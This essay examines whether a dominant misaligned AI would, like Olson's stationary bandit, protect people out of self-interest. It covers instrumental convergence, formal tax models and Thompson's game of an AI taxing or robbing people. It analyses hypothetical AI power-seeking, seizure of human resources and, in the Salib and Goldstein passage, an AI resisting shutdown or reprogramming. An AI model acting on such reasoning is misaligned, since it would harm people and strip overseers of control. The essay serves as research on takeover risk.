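# When would a dominant AI have an encompassing interest in human welfare?

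## Olson's idea and the question it raises about AI

The American economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, argued that a purely selfish ruler may still have good reason to keep order, stop others from robbing his subjects and pay for things that make them more productive. Because he takes a share of whatever the country produces, he has what Olson called an encompassing interest, which is a stake in a society's total output large enough that the holder gains from raising that output and loses from damaging it. Olson had kings, warlords and dictators in mind, but his argument assumes little about them except that they are strong, selfish and able to work out what benefits them, so it might apply to other kinds of ruler too. Suppose an AI system became more powerful than all human institutions and did not have human welfare among its aims. Would an encompassing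 interest lead it to protect people anyway?

Much technical work on AI safety goes into alignment, the effort to give AI systems the aims their designers want. The usual expectation is that if alignment fails in a system far stronger than humanity, people lose everything. That expectation is too bleak if Olson's incentive applies to AI, because a powerful AI with the wrong aims might then keep people safe, and maybe fairly prosperous, for its own benefit. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2026) built a model in which a sufficiently patient AI does roughly that. If the incentive does not apply, the argument is harmful, because anyone who relied on it would worry less about alignment or about letting one system grow so strong.

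### The warlord and the roving bandit

Olson began with a puzzle about where governments come from. Peace is a public good, like law or a power grid, because everyone in a territory shares its benefit. In a hunting band of 50 or 100 people, each family gets a noticeable part of that benefit and can tell the others it will cooperate if they do, so order can arise by agreement. In a society of a million, someone who helps establish order bears the full burden of that effort and gets about a millionth of the gain. Olson knew of no large society that had established peace by agreement, yet most large societies have avoided anarchy.

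Olson found his answer by chance while reading about a Chinese warlord. In the 1920s, men with private armies controlled much of China, taxed the population heavily and kept much of the money for themselves. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, and he had defeated the fairly large army of a roving bandit called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently much preferred him to the bandits. Their preference seems odd, because Feng had no more right to their money than White Wolf did, and he stayed and kept taking it instead of leaving after a robbery.

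The difference lies in what each kind of robber can expect from next year. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, with no stake in what his victims produce later. Leaving them something would gain him nothing. People who live under this kind of robbery grow and store little, and before long there is little to steal. A stationary bandit holds a territory, monopolises theft there and takes a regular share as tax. If he took the whole harvest this year there would be hardly any harvest next year, so he takes part of it. He drives off other thieves, because he cannot tax what they have stolen. His subjects can then count on keeping whatever the tax leaves them, which gives them a reason to save and invest, and his revenue rises with their income. For the same reason he forbids anyone to kill or maim them, and he pays for other public goods wherever these raise taxable income by enough.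 (Simple formulas give the tax rate and the level of spending that suit him best.)

Olson called this "the first blessing of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's image of self-interest serving other people through the market. Greed alone leads the bandit chief "to settle down, wear a crown, and replace anarchy with government", though he has no wish to found a state.

The Chinese story is weak evidence. It comes from a biography of Feng, and in the original, the claim about his subjects' preferences is qualified with "apparently". White Wolf's campaign took place in 1913 and 1914, before the decade of warlords, and it was a rebellion against the government in Beijing as well as a string of robberies. The story illustrates the logic, which has to be supported in other ways.

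Olson did not think that stationary bandits were kind. His article opens with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government because a king owns the country and, like the owner of a house, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson agreed that a king has an owner's reason to fix things, but pointed out that the king owns all the wealth in the country, including his subjects' capacity to work, and charges as much as he can for the use of every part of it. He raises taxes until a further increase would reduce his own revenue. He does not stop when he has enough for food and a palace, because most of the cost of autocrats comes from their appetite for armies, prestige and more territory.

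This is why Olson disliked the phrase "predatory state". A wolf preys on elk and does nothing for them, whereas the stationary bandit is more like a rancher "who makes sure that his cattle are protected and given water". The comparison can be taken further than Olson took it. A rancher pays for fences and water as long as an animal is worth more to him than its keep. He doesn't have to like cattle, which makes this a strong argument about selfish rulers. But the arrangement doesn't protect the animals once they are worth more as meat, or once he finds a more profitable use for the pasture.

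Even the rancher's kind of care depends on the ruler's time horizon, or how far ahead he counts gains, which depends on his patience and how long he expects to keep power. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and pays 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to be gone in a year gains more by seizing it, while one who expects to reign for decades and wants people to keep building mills gains more by leaving it alone. Olson wrote that an autocrat with no reason to consider future output has the incentives of a roving bandit "and that is what he becomes", even if he stays in one place. Uncertainty about next year's borders has a similar effect. Promises not to seize property are of limited help, because no judge can hold an absolute ruler to them, and his subjects know it. Because a longer horizon restrains the ruler, Olson thought subjects had good reason to mean it when they shouted "long live the king"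 and to accept hereditary succession.

Olson also conceded that pure self-interest is "much too simple" an account of human motives. Some of the restraint kings showed presumably came from religion, family feeling or pity. An AI with no regard for people would fit the assumption of pure self-interest better than any king did, but it would lack those other sources of restraint. The record of human rulers may therefore make an encompassing interest look more protective than it is.

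### Why many researchers expect an AI to seek resources

A dominant AI is an AI system, or a group acting as one, that no human institution or rival AI can overrule or punish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, calls much the same thing a "singleton". "Misaligned" has several definitions, some of them broad. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that under the broad ones, a system would count as misaligned if it valued people drinking green tea slightly too much. Olson's logic matters for a much stronger kind of misalignment, so here a misaligned AI is one whose aims give human welfare no weight for its own sake. Thompson defines it the same way. Such a system need not be hostile, but people matter to it only as means or obstacles.

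Many AI researchers expect a capable system of this kind to be dangerous whatever its particular aim. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the first well-known statement of the reason in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that keeps running and has more resources, so systems will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. His later paper, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the example of a robot built to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power and money would help it play better, so it also has a reason to get them, and it might use "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", whichever works, to get them from other people. Bostrom calls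 the general claim instrumental convergence. It may apply even to modest aims. Bostrom noted that an AI meant to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck its count, as long as using them had no downside for it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, express a version of this mathematically. They divide the universe into regions and consider an agent that is indifferent to what happens in one of them, such as the one where people live. If some course of action there yields at least as many resources as it uses, and those resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes something from that region. A slight concern for the region changes this only if it outweighs the gain. On this view, Earth is an attractive source of resources, since each square metre of land receives about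 ten million joules of sunlight a day.

The theorem doesn't establish whether the agent would take everything or, like a tax collector, take a share and leave the source productive. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's worked example, the agent burns nearly everything in the region it is indifferent to, but that toy universe contains only fuel, and nothing in it can regrow or do productive work. They expect such an agent to trade only while trade yields more than force, and they think that assuming trade yields more is reasonable only if the machine is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, similarly compared what an AI expects from cooperation with what it expects from aggression, which may fail. For a dominant AI, failure would be so unlikely that it would barely affect the comparison.

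Thorstad objects that power may be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it, let alone pursuing it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He says that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, studied agents with randomly selected desires and did find some built-in biases, including one towards keeping their current desires. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, proved that power is useful for most goals under several exact definitions of power. He added that this may predict little, because without knowing an agent's aims, one often cannot tell which of its options gives it more power.

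These objections are strongest against the claim that a dominant, misaligned AI will arise, and weaker once we suppose that one has. Thorstad's bank is safe from him because he cares about other people, which a misaligned AI by definition does not (it might have some other scruple, but we can't assume so). Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That chance would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless they were already very well placed or would lose a lot by trying.

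Olson's logic and the researchers' expectation conflict less than they seem to, because both describe an agent that does whatever gains it the most. Bostrom even allowed that promoting human welfare might, in some situations, be the best way for an AI to calculate more digits of pi. But he worried that when the situation changed and the AI expected more digits from destroying humanity, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". The two sides disagree mostly on a question of fact, namely whether living, working people are worth more to such a system than the land, energy and materials they use.

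### Three stakes and four conditions

An AI with an interest in a healthy society would not necessarily look after people. "An interest in a healthy society" could mean at least three different interests.

Any AI that runs on power stations and chip factories has a stake in stability, meaning the absence of war, sabotage and breakdown. But that doesn't guarantee a stake in human welfare, because a territory can also be stable when its inhabitants are under guard or when few of them are left.

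A stake in human output, the rancher's stake, is an interest in what people produce. For Olson, this was the same as an encompassing interest because every society he wrote about got its output from human work. With capable machines, the two can differ. An AI could have a stake in everything a society produces, and gain from every increase, while the human share shrank towards nothing.

Someone with a stake in human welfare loses when people live worse, whether or not they produce less. Parents have this stake in their children. A misaligned AI does not have it, so it would take care of people only as far as doing so helped stability or output. The stationary bandit forbids murder because his subjects pay tax, but that reason does not cover people too old or ill ever to pay any.

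Self-interest will lead an AI to protect people for what they produce only if four conditions hold. First, the AI must be patient, giving real weight to what it will receive much later. Second, its rule must be secure, because even a patient ruler will take what he can now if he expects to lose power soon. Olson wrote at length about both conditions, and a dominant AI may satisfy them better than any dynasty has.

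To have an encompassing interest in human welfare, a dominant AI must also need human work. Olson could mostly take this need for granted in human rulers. The one exception in his article is hunting bands, which he observed have little or no reason to keep slaves, since captives do not produce enough beyond their own subsistence to make guarding them worthwhile. An AI would similarly weigh what people produce against their upkeep (the land, energy and goods needed to keep them alive and working) plus whatever machines could do with the same land and energy. The hunters could leave their neighbours alone, but an AI might not if it had a use for their land.

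The last condition is that the AI needs work that people do well only when they are treated well. Olson's subjects produce more when they can keep part of what they make, so the ruler leaves them part of it. If the work an AI needs calls for health, education, initiative and some trust in the future, the AI has to provide those things or let people provide them for themselves. But if hungry and frightened people can do the work nearly as well, even a patient and secure AI that needed human labour would have little reason to care how people lived, as long as they could keep working.

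## How much a self-interested ruler taxes and invests: the formal theory

Olson and another economist, Martin McGuire, turned the argument about stationary bandits into a mathematical model in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (McGuire and Olson 1996). The mathematics is fairly simple, and it helps to distinguish how much a country produces from how much of that its people get to keep, which are easy to confuse.

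### The ruler's two decisions

The ruler chooses a tax rate T, which is the fraction of everyone's income that he takes, and an amount G to spend on public goods such as courts, roads and protection from thieves. The country's output Y depends on both, so economists write it as Y(T, G). Spending raises output because courts and roads make work more productive. Taxes lower it because people work and invest less when they keep less of the proceeds. The ruler collects T × Y, pays for G and keeps the rest, so he picks the T and G that make this as large as possible:

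T·Y(T, G) − G

Nobody else's income appears in the expression, and his subjects affect it only through what they produce.

Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate the model and derive two conditions that hold when the ruler has done as well as he can. The first concerns the tax rate. A slightly higher rate brings in more from the income people already earn, but it also shrinks that income, and the ruler loses his share of whatever disappears. He stops raising the rate when the gain and the loss are equal:

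Y + T·Y_T = 0

Y_T is the change in output as the tax rate rises, and it is negative. The condition holds at the peak of the revenue curve, beyond which a higher rate brings in less money.

The second condition concerns spending. One more unit of public goods costs the ruler 1 and raises output by some amount Y_G, of which he receives the fraction T. He goes on spending until T·Y_G = 1, or in other words until

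Y_G = 1/T

Under the reciprocal rule, a ruler who takes a third of all income pays for a public good only if it adds at least three units to output for each unit he spends, since he gets back only one of the three. Suppose a road costs 1 million and would add 2 million to output. The country would gain from it, but the ruler would get back only about 670,000, so he wouldn't build it.

Olson argued that, by the same rule, an interest group stops taking more when another unit of gain would reduce national output by the reciprocal of the group's share of national income. An autocrat with a share of one half stops when another unit of revenue would reduce output by two units. A lobby that represents 1 per cent of national income has no reason to stop until taking another unit would reduce output by a hundred units. Olson saw this as the advantage of a ruler with a large stake over many small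 groups that can each take something and have almost no reason to limit the damage.

### An invented country

Some numbers make the model easier to judge. They are made up for illustration and come from neither McGuire and Olson nor any real economy. Suppose that

Y = (1 − T) × 20√G

Each further unit of public spending adds less to output than the one before, because of the square root. The factor (1 − T) makes output fall steadily as the tax rate rises, reaching zero at 100 per cent.

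The ruler's revenue is T(1 − T) × 20√G. T(1 − T) is largest when T is one half, however much he spends, so he taxes at 50 per cent. After spending G on public goods, he has 5√G − G left, which is largest when G is 6.25. Output is then 25. His subjects keep 12.5 and he collects 12.5. He spends 6.25 of that on public goods and keeps the other 6.25. At that point one more unit of spending would raise output by about two, as the reciprocal rule requires.

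Suppose the same country has a government that serves all its subjects but has to raise money through the same kind of tax. It keeps nothing for itself, so T × Y equals G. People are then left with 400 × T(1 − T)³, which is largest when T is one quarter. The government spends about 14.1 on public goods, output is about 56.3, and people keep about 42.2. The autocrat taxes at twice that rate, spends less than half as much on public goods, and leaves his subjects with less than a third of what they would keep under this government. They are still much better off than they would be without public goods, because the country would then produce nothing.

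His subjects might hope to make up the shortfall by paying for extra roads and courts themselves. Azfar and McGuire imagined a province whose democratic government may tax and spend on top of what the autocrat does, and proved that it would serve its citizens best by doing neither. Suppose a province in the invented country added one percentage point to the autocrat's 50 per cent tax and spent all the proceeds on public goods. The tax would lower output by about 0.5 and the spending would raise it by about 0.5, so output would stay at 25 while people paid 0.25 more in tax. The autocrat has already raised taxes to the point where further public goods are not worth their cost to the people who would pay for them. The proof assumes that the province can raise money only through the same damaging kind of tax, which may understate what neighbours can arrange among themselves.

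### Rulers who also earn a living

An autocrat in this model has no income except tax, but members of a ruling majority also earn money from jobs and businesses. Olson pointed out that at the tax rate that maximizes revenue, a small cut costs the treasury nothing and raises the majority's market income. A majority therefore always prefers a lower rate than an autocrat would choose, even if it is just as selfish.

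McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, writes the ruling group's total share of output as S = F + (1 − F)T, where F is the fraction of market income that its members earn and T is the tax rate. When F is zero, S equals the tax rate and the group is an autocrat. As F rises, the group taxes less, and once F passes a threshold, it taxes only to pay for public goods. McGuire and Olson call such a group a "super-encompassing" interest.

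In the invented country, the threshold is one third of market income. A group that earns a quarter sets the tax at about 33 per cent and keeps a surplus of 3.7. A group that earns a third or more takes no surplus. It taxes at 25 per cent and spends 14.1, as a government devoted to everyone would, so two thirds of the population could have no say in government and be no worse off.

McGuire and Olson describe this result as a hidden hand that leads the ruling power "to treat those subject to its power as well as it treats itself". Powell and Coyne (2003), in *Do Pessimistic Assumptions About Human Behavior Justify Government?*, read the sentence as a claim about stationary bandits and object that, taken literally, it would mean there is no difference between paying taxes and receiving them. The objection would be fair as a criticism of what the model implies for autocrats, but Azfar and McGuire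 make the claim only about super-encompassing interests, and Olson's ordinary bandit treats his subjects worse than himself.

A dominant AI might become a super-encompassing interest if it owned factories and power stations that produced a third of everything, or much more. But the result for super-encompassing groups depends on McGuire's stated assumption that the ruling group must tax itself at the same rate as everyone else. If a group with a third of the invented country's productive capacity could exempt itself, it would tax the others at the autocrat's 50 per cent, and they would keep about 16.7 between them instead of the 28.1 they keep when the group pays the same tax. That is still twice the 8.3 they would keep under the pure autocrat, because the exempt group wants good public services for its own production and spends 25 on them. An AI with its own productive property might also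 benefit people incidentally, if they could use the same services its machines needed.

### When taking more no longer reduces output

So far, the subjects' main protection has been that heavy taxes discourage work. The autocrat stops at 50 per cent only because a higher rate would reduce his revenue. He would take more if he could do so without anyone working less.

Economists study this case with a lump-sum tax, which is the same however much a person earns and so doesn't reduce the reward for extra work. In the invented country, the factor (1 − T) disappears and output becomes 20√G. Suppose that people need 5 between them to stay alive and working. The ruler now takes everything above that. Since he gets every extra unit of output, he spends on public goods until the last unit spent adds just one unit of output, which happens at G = 100. Output rises to 200, his subjects get 5, and he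 keeps 95 after paying for the public goods.

| Who rules the invented country | Public spending | Output | People keep | Ruler clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat, ordinary tax | 6.25 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Government serving everyone, ordinary tax | 14.1 | 56.3 | 42.2 | 0 |
| Autocrat, lump-sum tax | 100 | 200 | 5 | 95 |
| Government serving everyone, lump-sum tax | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

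Under the lump-sum tax, the autocrat runs the country as productively as the most benevolent government could, with the same roads and the same order. He has the largest possible stake in output, yet his subjects are worse off than under the less efficient autocrat, who produced an eighth as much. Ranking the two by economic growth or infrastructure spending would wrongly suggest that the first is better for his subjects.

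McGuire found that when people can choose how much to work, a selfish autocrat may provide more public goods than a perfectly benevolent government would. A ruler who takes most of people's income makes them poorer, and poorer people will usually give up leisure to earn more. Their extra labour raises the return on public investment, so the autocrat may invest more. McGuire showed that the autocrat can also provide more than the benevolent government under an ordinary income tax, if people work more when their pay falls.

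McGuire calls lump-sum taxation unrealistic because it implies perfect information that costs nothing to gather. Human rulers have mostly had to tax everyone by a crude common rule and accept that people work less as a result. A ruler would come closer to the extreme case if it could watch work closely enough to tell idleness from bad luck, and closer still if it knew exactly how much each person could bear and charged them that amount. Olson later used a related idea, a ruler who taxes different parts of people's income at different rates, to help explain high investment in the Soviet economy. An AI more capable than all human institutions would probably be better than any tax office at the observation and calculation such taxation requires, and this would make Olson's incentive less protective.

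In McGuire's model, the autocrat must leave his subjects a minimum level of well-being because he loses power if they fall below it. He has to know this minimum, which presumably depends on what people will put up with before they revolt. A dominant AI has no revolt to fear, so it would only have to leave people enough for their upkeep, which may be much less.

People fare better under a self-interested ruler if they produce more when they live better. If c is the amount they receive and output depends on it, the ruler maximises Y(G, c) − G − c. He then raises c only as long as another unit of it adds at least one unit of output. A ruler who needed healthy and well-educated workers might therefore leave them far more than subsistence, but he would have no such reason to give anything to people whose output doesn't depend on their comfort.

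### Short horizons and broken promises

None of these formulas includes time. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, points out that McGuire and Olson's model contains no formal argument for Olson's best-known claim, that a bandit who stays is better than one who moves on. The model assumes a ruler who already plans for the long run. Olson added an informal argument about shorter horizons, that a ruler gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield while he is in power.

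Take the mill worth 100 that pays 10 a year in tax, starting now. To compare the two sums, the ruler has to put a present value on later payments. His discount factor δ is the value today of one unit that he will receive next year. If he also has a probability s of surviving in office from each year to the next, the expected value of the tax is

10 / (1 − δs)

A patient ruler with a δ of 0.95 who is certain to stay in power values the tax at 200 and leaves the mill alone. An equally patient ruler with a one in ten chance of losing power each year values it at about 69 and seizes the mill. A perfectly secure ruler with a δ of only 0.8 values the tax at 50 and also seizes the mill. Because δ is multiplied by the yearly chance of keeping power, a lot of patience cannot make up for a serious lack of security, or the reverse.

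The calculation depends on the assumption that a seized mill is worth 100 to the ruler. If he could run it as well as the miller does, he would get the miller's income as well as the tax every year, and greater patience would make both seizing the mill and taxing it more valuable to him. His reason to leave the mill alone would then be that other people will not build new mills if they expect to lose them. If he could also build mills as cheaply as his subjects, he would not have that reason either.

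Olson added that a ruler with a short horizon also gains by repudiating his debts, ceasing to enforce long-term contracts and printing money that he can spend before prices rise. Insecurity may also distort what he builds. *When Is a State Predatory?* (Robinson 1999) models public investment that is good for the economy but also makes people outside the ruling group better able to compete for power. In the model, rulers invest too little, especially where power is very profitable and the country is rich in natural resources. A dominant AI that people could not challenge would not have this motive to neglect roads or schools.

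Even a patient ruler has trouble getting the full benefit of his patience, because his subjects have to believe in it. In McGuire's version of the model, the ruler first announces a tax rate and people then decide how much to work. He cannot raise the tax after the harvest. Olson thought his own model was too optimistic for this reason. No judge can enforce a ruler's promises, and he may become short-sighted if he falls ill, faces a plot or has no heir, so people invest less than the announced tax would justify. Olson claimed that no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers had ever respected their subjects' property and contracts throughout.

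Powell and Coyne make a similar point with a small game between a citizen and a government. Two neighbours who have agreed not to steal can each punish a breach by stealing back, but a citizen cannot do that to a government, because the government would punish the retaliation. In their example, the government gains by breaking the agreement whatever the citizen does, and the citizen's best response is to keep obeying. The government leaves the citizen a little only so that the citizen still has a reason to obey.

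Human rulers can have self-interested reasons for restraint. Skaperdas describes work by Roger Myerson in which rulers do better under constitutional checks on their own power. Skaperdas also describes a model by Grossman and Noh in which heavy taxes and poor public services make a successful revolt more likely, so a ruler who wants a long reign has to be moderate. Both restraints depend on someone who can remove the ruler or at least make trouble for him. A dominant AI would have the long horizon that Olson wanted rulers to have, but gaining it would mean losing the threats that made moderation useful. The theory gives no general reason to think that the people it ruled would be better off as a result.

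### Rulers who are worse than anarchy

In Moselle and Polak's *A Model of a Predatory State* (2001), rulers extort taxes for their own ends, and both output and popular welfare can end up lower than under anarchy or organised banditry. This contradicts Olson, who was sure that a stationary bandit was better for his subjects than no ruler at all.

Moselle and Polak's predatory state may provide public goods, so an observer could mistake it for a state that rests on some sort of agreement with its people. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Moselle and Polak, 1997) gives protection and irrigation as examples of such goods. But the ruler chooses public goods to raise revenue, and this doesn't necessarily raise welfare. Moselle and Polak find that the ability to provide public goods can even leave people worse off, because the ruler changes the tax as well.

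Irrigation is one way this might happen. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a canal raises a district's output from 25 to 50. The ruler controls the sluice gates and can cut off anyone who doesn't pay, so he can raise the tax from 50 to 80 per cent. The farmers then grow twice as much but keep only 10, down from 12.5, while the ruler's revenue more than triples.

Olson rules this out by assuming that the tax rate that brings in the most revenue stays the same whatever the ruler spends on public goods, as it does in the invented country above. People then keep a fixed fraction of their output, so they must gain when output grows. If public goods also make people easier to tax, that fraction changes and people need not gain. McGuire and Olson's model also treats every public good as an aid to production. It leaves out things that people simply enjoy or need, such as a park or care for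 the dying, so it cannot account for a ruler's neglect of them.

Whether a ruler improves on anarchy also depends on how much people produce under anarchy. Olson described life among roving bandits as having little or no production, and Azfar and McGuire's version of the model sets output at zero when there are no taxes and no public goods. A ruler can hardly do worse than that. A state can be worse than anarchy only if people produced something under anarchy, as they surely did in many places.

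Moselle and Polak's conclusions remained fairly pessimistic even when they extended their model, in the 1997 version, to a king who rules for a long time and whose taxes people learn to anticipate. A weak state that is still emerging from banditry can also lower output and welfare, and a corrupt one that makes side deals with bandits is especially bad for both, though good for revenue. Moselle and Polak also suggest that poverty may cause statelessness, the reverse of what people usually assume. Presumably a region can be too poor to be worth ruling.

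Konrad and Skaperdas (2006), in *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, reach a similar result with an argument that is easier to follow. In their simplest example, each peasant divides one unit of time between farming and guarding the crop. The share of the crop a peasant keeps from bandits equals the share of time spent guarding it. Peasants do best by splitting their time equally, which leaves each with a quarter of what a full-time farmer could grow without theft. Half the population lives by banditry, because it yields just as much.

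Now a ruler arrives, hires guards and gets rid of the bandits. In Skaperdas's version, if the ruler is no better than the bandits at taking from peasants, output rises from 25 to 40 per cent of what the population could produce if everybody farmed all the time. Each peasant still gets 25 per cent, and the ruler takes the entire gain. If the ruler is better than the bandits at extraction, peasants spend more of their time hiding and defending their crops from him, and each ends up with 4/27, or about 15 per cent. Output falls to 30 per cent. In Konrad and Skaperdas's version, the ruler also needs an elite corps to control his guards, and if the corps takes up more than a sixth of the population, total output is lower than it was under anarchy.

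Konrad and Skaperdas contrast this outcome with McGuire and Olson's, and attribute it to a ruler who is very good at taking and cannot commit to taking less. But being able to commit might not lower the tax. In Skaperdas's version, the more extractive ruler earns about 1 per cent more than the less extractive one, while each peasant loses about 40 per cent. Skaperdas observes that the ruler would not want to bind himself to the lower tax even if he could. It would reduce his income slightly, and he gives no weight to the peasants' losses.

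Grossman (2002), in *Make us a king*, starts from very similar assumptions but reaches a more favourable view of kings. People in his model also choose between producing and preying on others. When predation is very effective, anarchy leaves people badly off, because many become predators and the rest use much of what they have to guard against them. Grossman shows that in this case everyone is better off with a king, even one who taxes purely for the benefit of a ruling elite. The king deters predation, a public good that individual producers supply too little of. He also has to keep taxes moderate, because heavily taxed producers can turn to predation, and the more effective predation is, the more he must restrain taxes.

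Grossman deliberately leaves aside whether the king can be trusted to keep to his tax rate, which is half of Konrad and Skaperdas's explanation. The models also differ over what people can do about a greedy ruler. In Grossman's model, subjects can stop producing and live by theft. Konrad and Skaperdas's peasants can also turn to banditry, but in the worked examples the ruler hires enough guards to stop all theft, so the peasants can only spend more effort keeping their crops from him. A dominant AI with good surveillance would probably prevent people from either living by theft or hiding what they produce, so neither would limit how much it took.

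In this theory, competition between rulers does not help the peasants. When Konrad and Skaperdas allow several lords to fight over the same peasants, each lord hires warriors to hold his land against the others, and in the long run output falls almost to its level under anarchy. In one of Skaperdas's examples, half the population farms, an eighth are guards and three eighths are warriors. Self-governing villages would treat their members best, but they have to stay small to keep everyone contributing, and in Konrad and Skaperdas's examples they lacked the resources to defend themselves against the lords. A dominant AI would have no rivals to fight, so it could save everything the lords spend on warriors, but nothing in the model would give the peasants any of that saving.

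## A model of a superintelligence that taxes people instead of robbing them

Thompson imagines a misaligned superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It can either pay for the zinc or take it. The paper, first released in November 2025, works through four games in which people have less and less hold over the AI. In the first, they can punish it for stealing. In the second, they can't punish it, but they can move to the territory of a rival AI. In the third, a single AI rules and there is nowhere to go. In the fourth, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. Thompson concludes that people lose everything only if they cannot punish the AI, they cannot escape it, and it is impatient.

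Nobody appears to have published a detailed reply to the paper. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*, a short post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the abstract and welcomes the paper as one of the few serious models of the subject, but does not assess the argument.

### People can punish theft

The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, people decide whether to punish it, for instance with fines, limits on its electricity or the loss of its internet access. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, next best if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. People will punish it only if that costs them less than the theft did. If the AI steals zinc worth 10 and punishing it would cost 15, people won't punish it. The AI can predict this, so it steals. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by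 AIs, just as societies tolerate some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much.

Threatening an AI with punishment works only if it can avoid the punishment by behaving well. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that under present law it often can't. They model a game in which each side can try to disable or destroy the other. A company that owns a partly misaligned AI gains by shutting it down or reprogramming it, and the AI gains by resisting, because it can't reach its goal otherwise. Attacking is each side's best move regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The threat of a fine therefore does little to deter an AI that already expects its owner to switch it off.

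Their remedy is to give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, so that both sides can expect more from years of small trades than from one decisive fight. They say a single peace agreement would not work because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. The remedy requires people to have something worth buying and courts to be able to enforce a contract against an AI. No court could enforce one against a dominant AI, and Thompson's other three games include no threat of punishment.

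### People can move to a rival

Now suppose there are several superintelligences, each too strong for people to punish and each in control of its own territory. People cannot stop the local AI from stealing, but they can move part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. The AI can now do what Thompson calls skimming, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. The game repeats forever, and people's strategy is to leave for good if the AI ever takes everything. A patient AI therefore skims, because it would lose many years of smaller takings if it took everything once.

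The threat to leave restrains the local AI only if the rival would take less. Thompson assumes that it would, and suggests that the rival may want less zinc or be more benevolent. A patient rival would also have its own reason to skim. The model is more fragile in assuming that the local AI never tries to fence people in, as many human rulers have done, and that the AIs don't fight over territory. In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, where peasants stay put and lords compete by hiring warriors, competition leaves the peasants no better off. Which model fits better depends on whether people can leave an AI's territory more easily than an AI can seize its rival's. Studies of gangs that extort money from the same neighbourhoods offer some evidence on how this works among humans.

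### One AI rules and nobody can leave

The third game applies Olson's argument directly. It uses three payoffs, each an amount that the AI receives in one period. (The letters T and s stood for a tax rate and a chance of staying in power in the earlier formulas, but here both are amounts.)

- S is what the AI gets by stealing everything people have.
- T is what it gets by taxing them, which leaves them enough to make it worth their while to go on producing.
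- s is what it gets in each period after it has stolen everything, when people have little reason to make much and it takes whatever they do make.

S is larger than T, which is larger than s. Buying the zinc would earn the AI less than any of these, because it would have to give something in return, so it never buys. The people in this game make no choices.

With a discount factor of δ, an AI that taxes forever has an income worth T / (1 − δ) today. An AI that steals gets S immediately and s in every later period, which is worth S + δs / (1 − δ). It therefore prefers to tax if

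T / (1 − δ) ≥ S + δs / (1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the condition becomes 90δ ≥ 60, so the AI taxes if δ is at least 2/3. By taxing instead of stealing, it gives up 60 now and gains 30 in every later period. At δ = 0.9, taxing is worth 400 and stealing 190. At δ = 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and stealing 110.

A δ of 2/3 requires only modest patience. If each period is a year, an agent with that discount factor would rather have 70 today than 100 next year, and most people are more patient than that. This is why Thompson describes the conditions for restraint as "surprisingly weak".

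But an AI can meet the condition and still leave people very little. Suppose people would go on producing 100 even if the AI took 90. Then T is 90, and the AI prefers taxing to robbing whenever δ is above 1/9. The more it can take without discouraging work, the less patience it needs to prefer taxing. McGuire and Olson's ruler chooses a tax rate and has to consider how people respond to it, whereas Thompson takes T as given. In the third game, a tax that left people barely enough to live on would count as a success.

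The result is also sensitive to s. If frightened people under guard still yielded 30 a period after losing everything, the AI would need a δ of about 0.86 to prefer taxing. No amount of patience would make it prefer taxing if they yielded 40, or if it could run the mines with its own machines and make a profit of 40 or more a period. Thompson rules out these cases by assuming that theft ruins future production, which is true when production depends on people who have just lost everything they own.

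### Would the AI be patient?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, giving the future much more weight than a person would. A digital system has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future.

But an immortal system could still be impatient, since its aim might concern only the next hour. Backups also don't protect it from losing power. In the example, an AI with a δ of 0.95 and a 30 per cent chance each year of losing its position to another AI has an effective discount factor of 0.665, which is just low enough for it to steal.

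A patient AI may also steal because it can invest the zinc it seizes. Suppose it can turn the zinc into machines that build more machines, and its stock grows by 50 per cent a year. Having 100 today is then as good as having 150 next year, which affects its decision exactly as a δ of 2/3 would. If its stock grows faster than that, the AI in the example steals no matter how much it cares about the distant future, unless the human economy grows quickly too. Thompson's model leaves out investment, so the AI can only compare one stream of zinc with another. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible in the long run would have a strong reason to invest early.

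The same condition led Thompson to warn that making AIs short-sighted could backfire, because a powerful AI with a low δ is the kind that steals everything. Some researchers have proposed giving AIs short-sighted aims, and Thompson cites the philosophers Joe Carlsmith and Elliott Thornley as suggesting that such systems would be less likely to seek power or resist being shut down. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) had already proposed studying how steep discounting affects the way AIs acquire resources.

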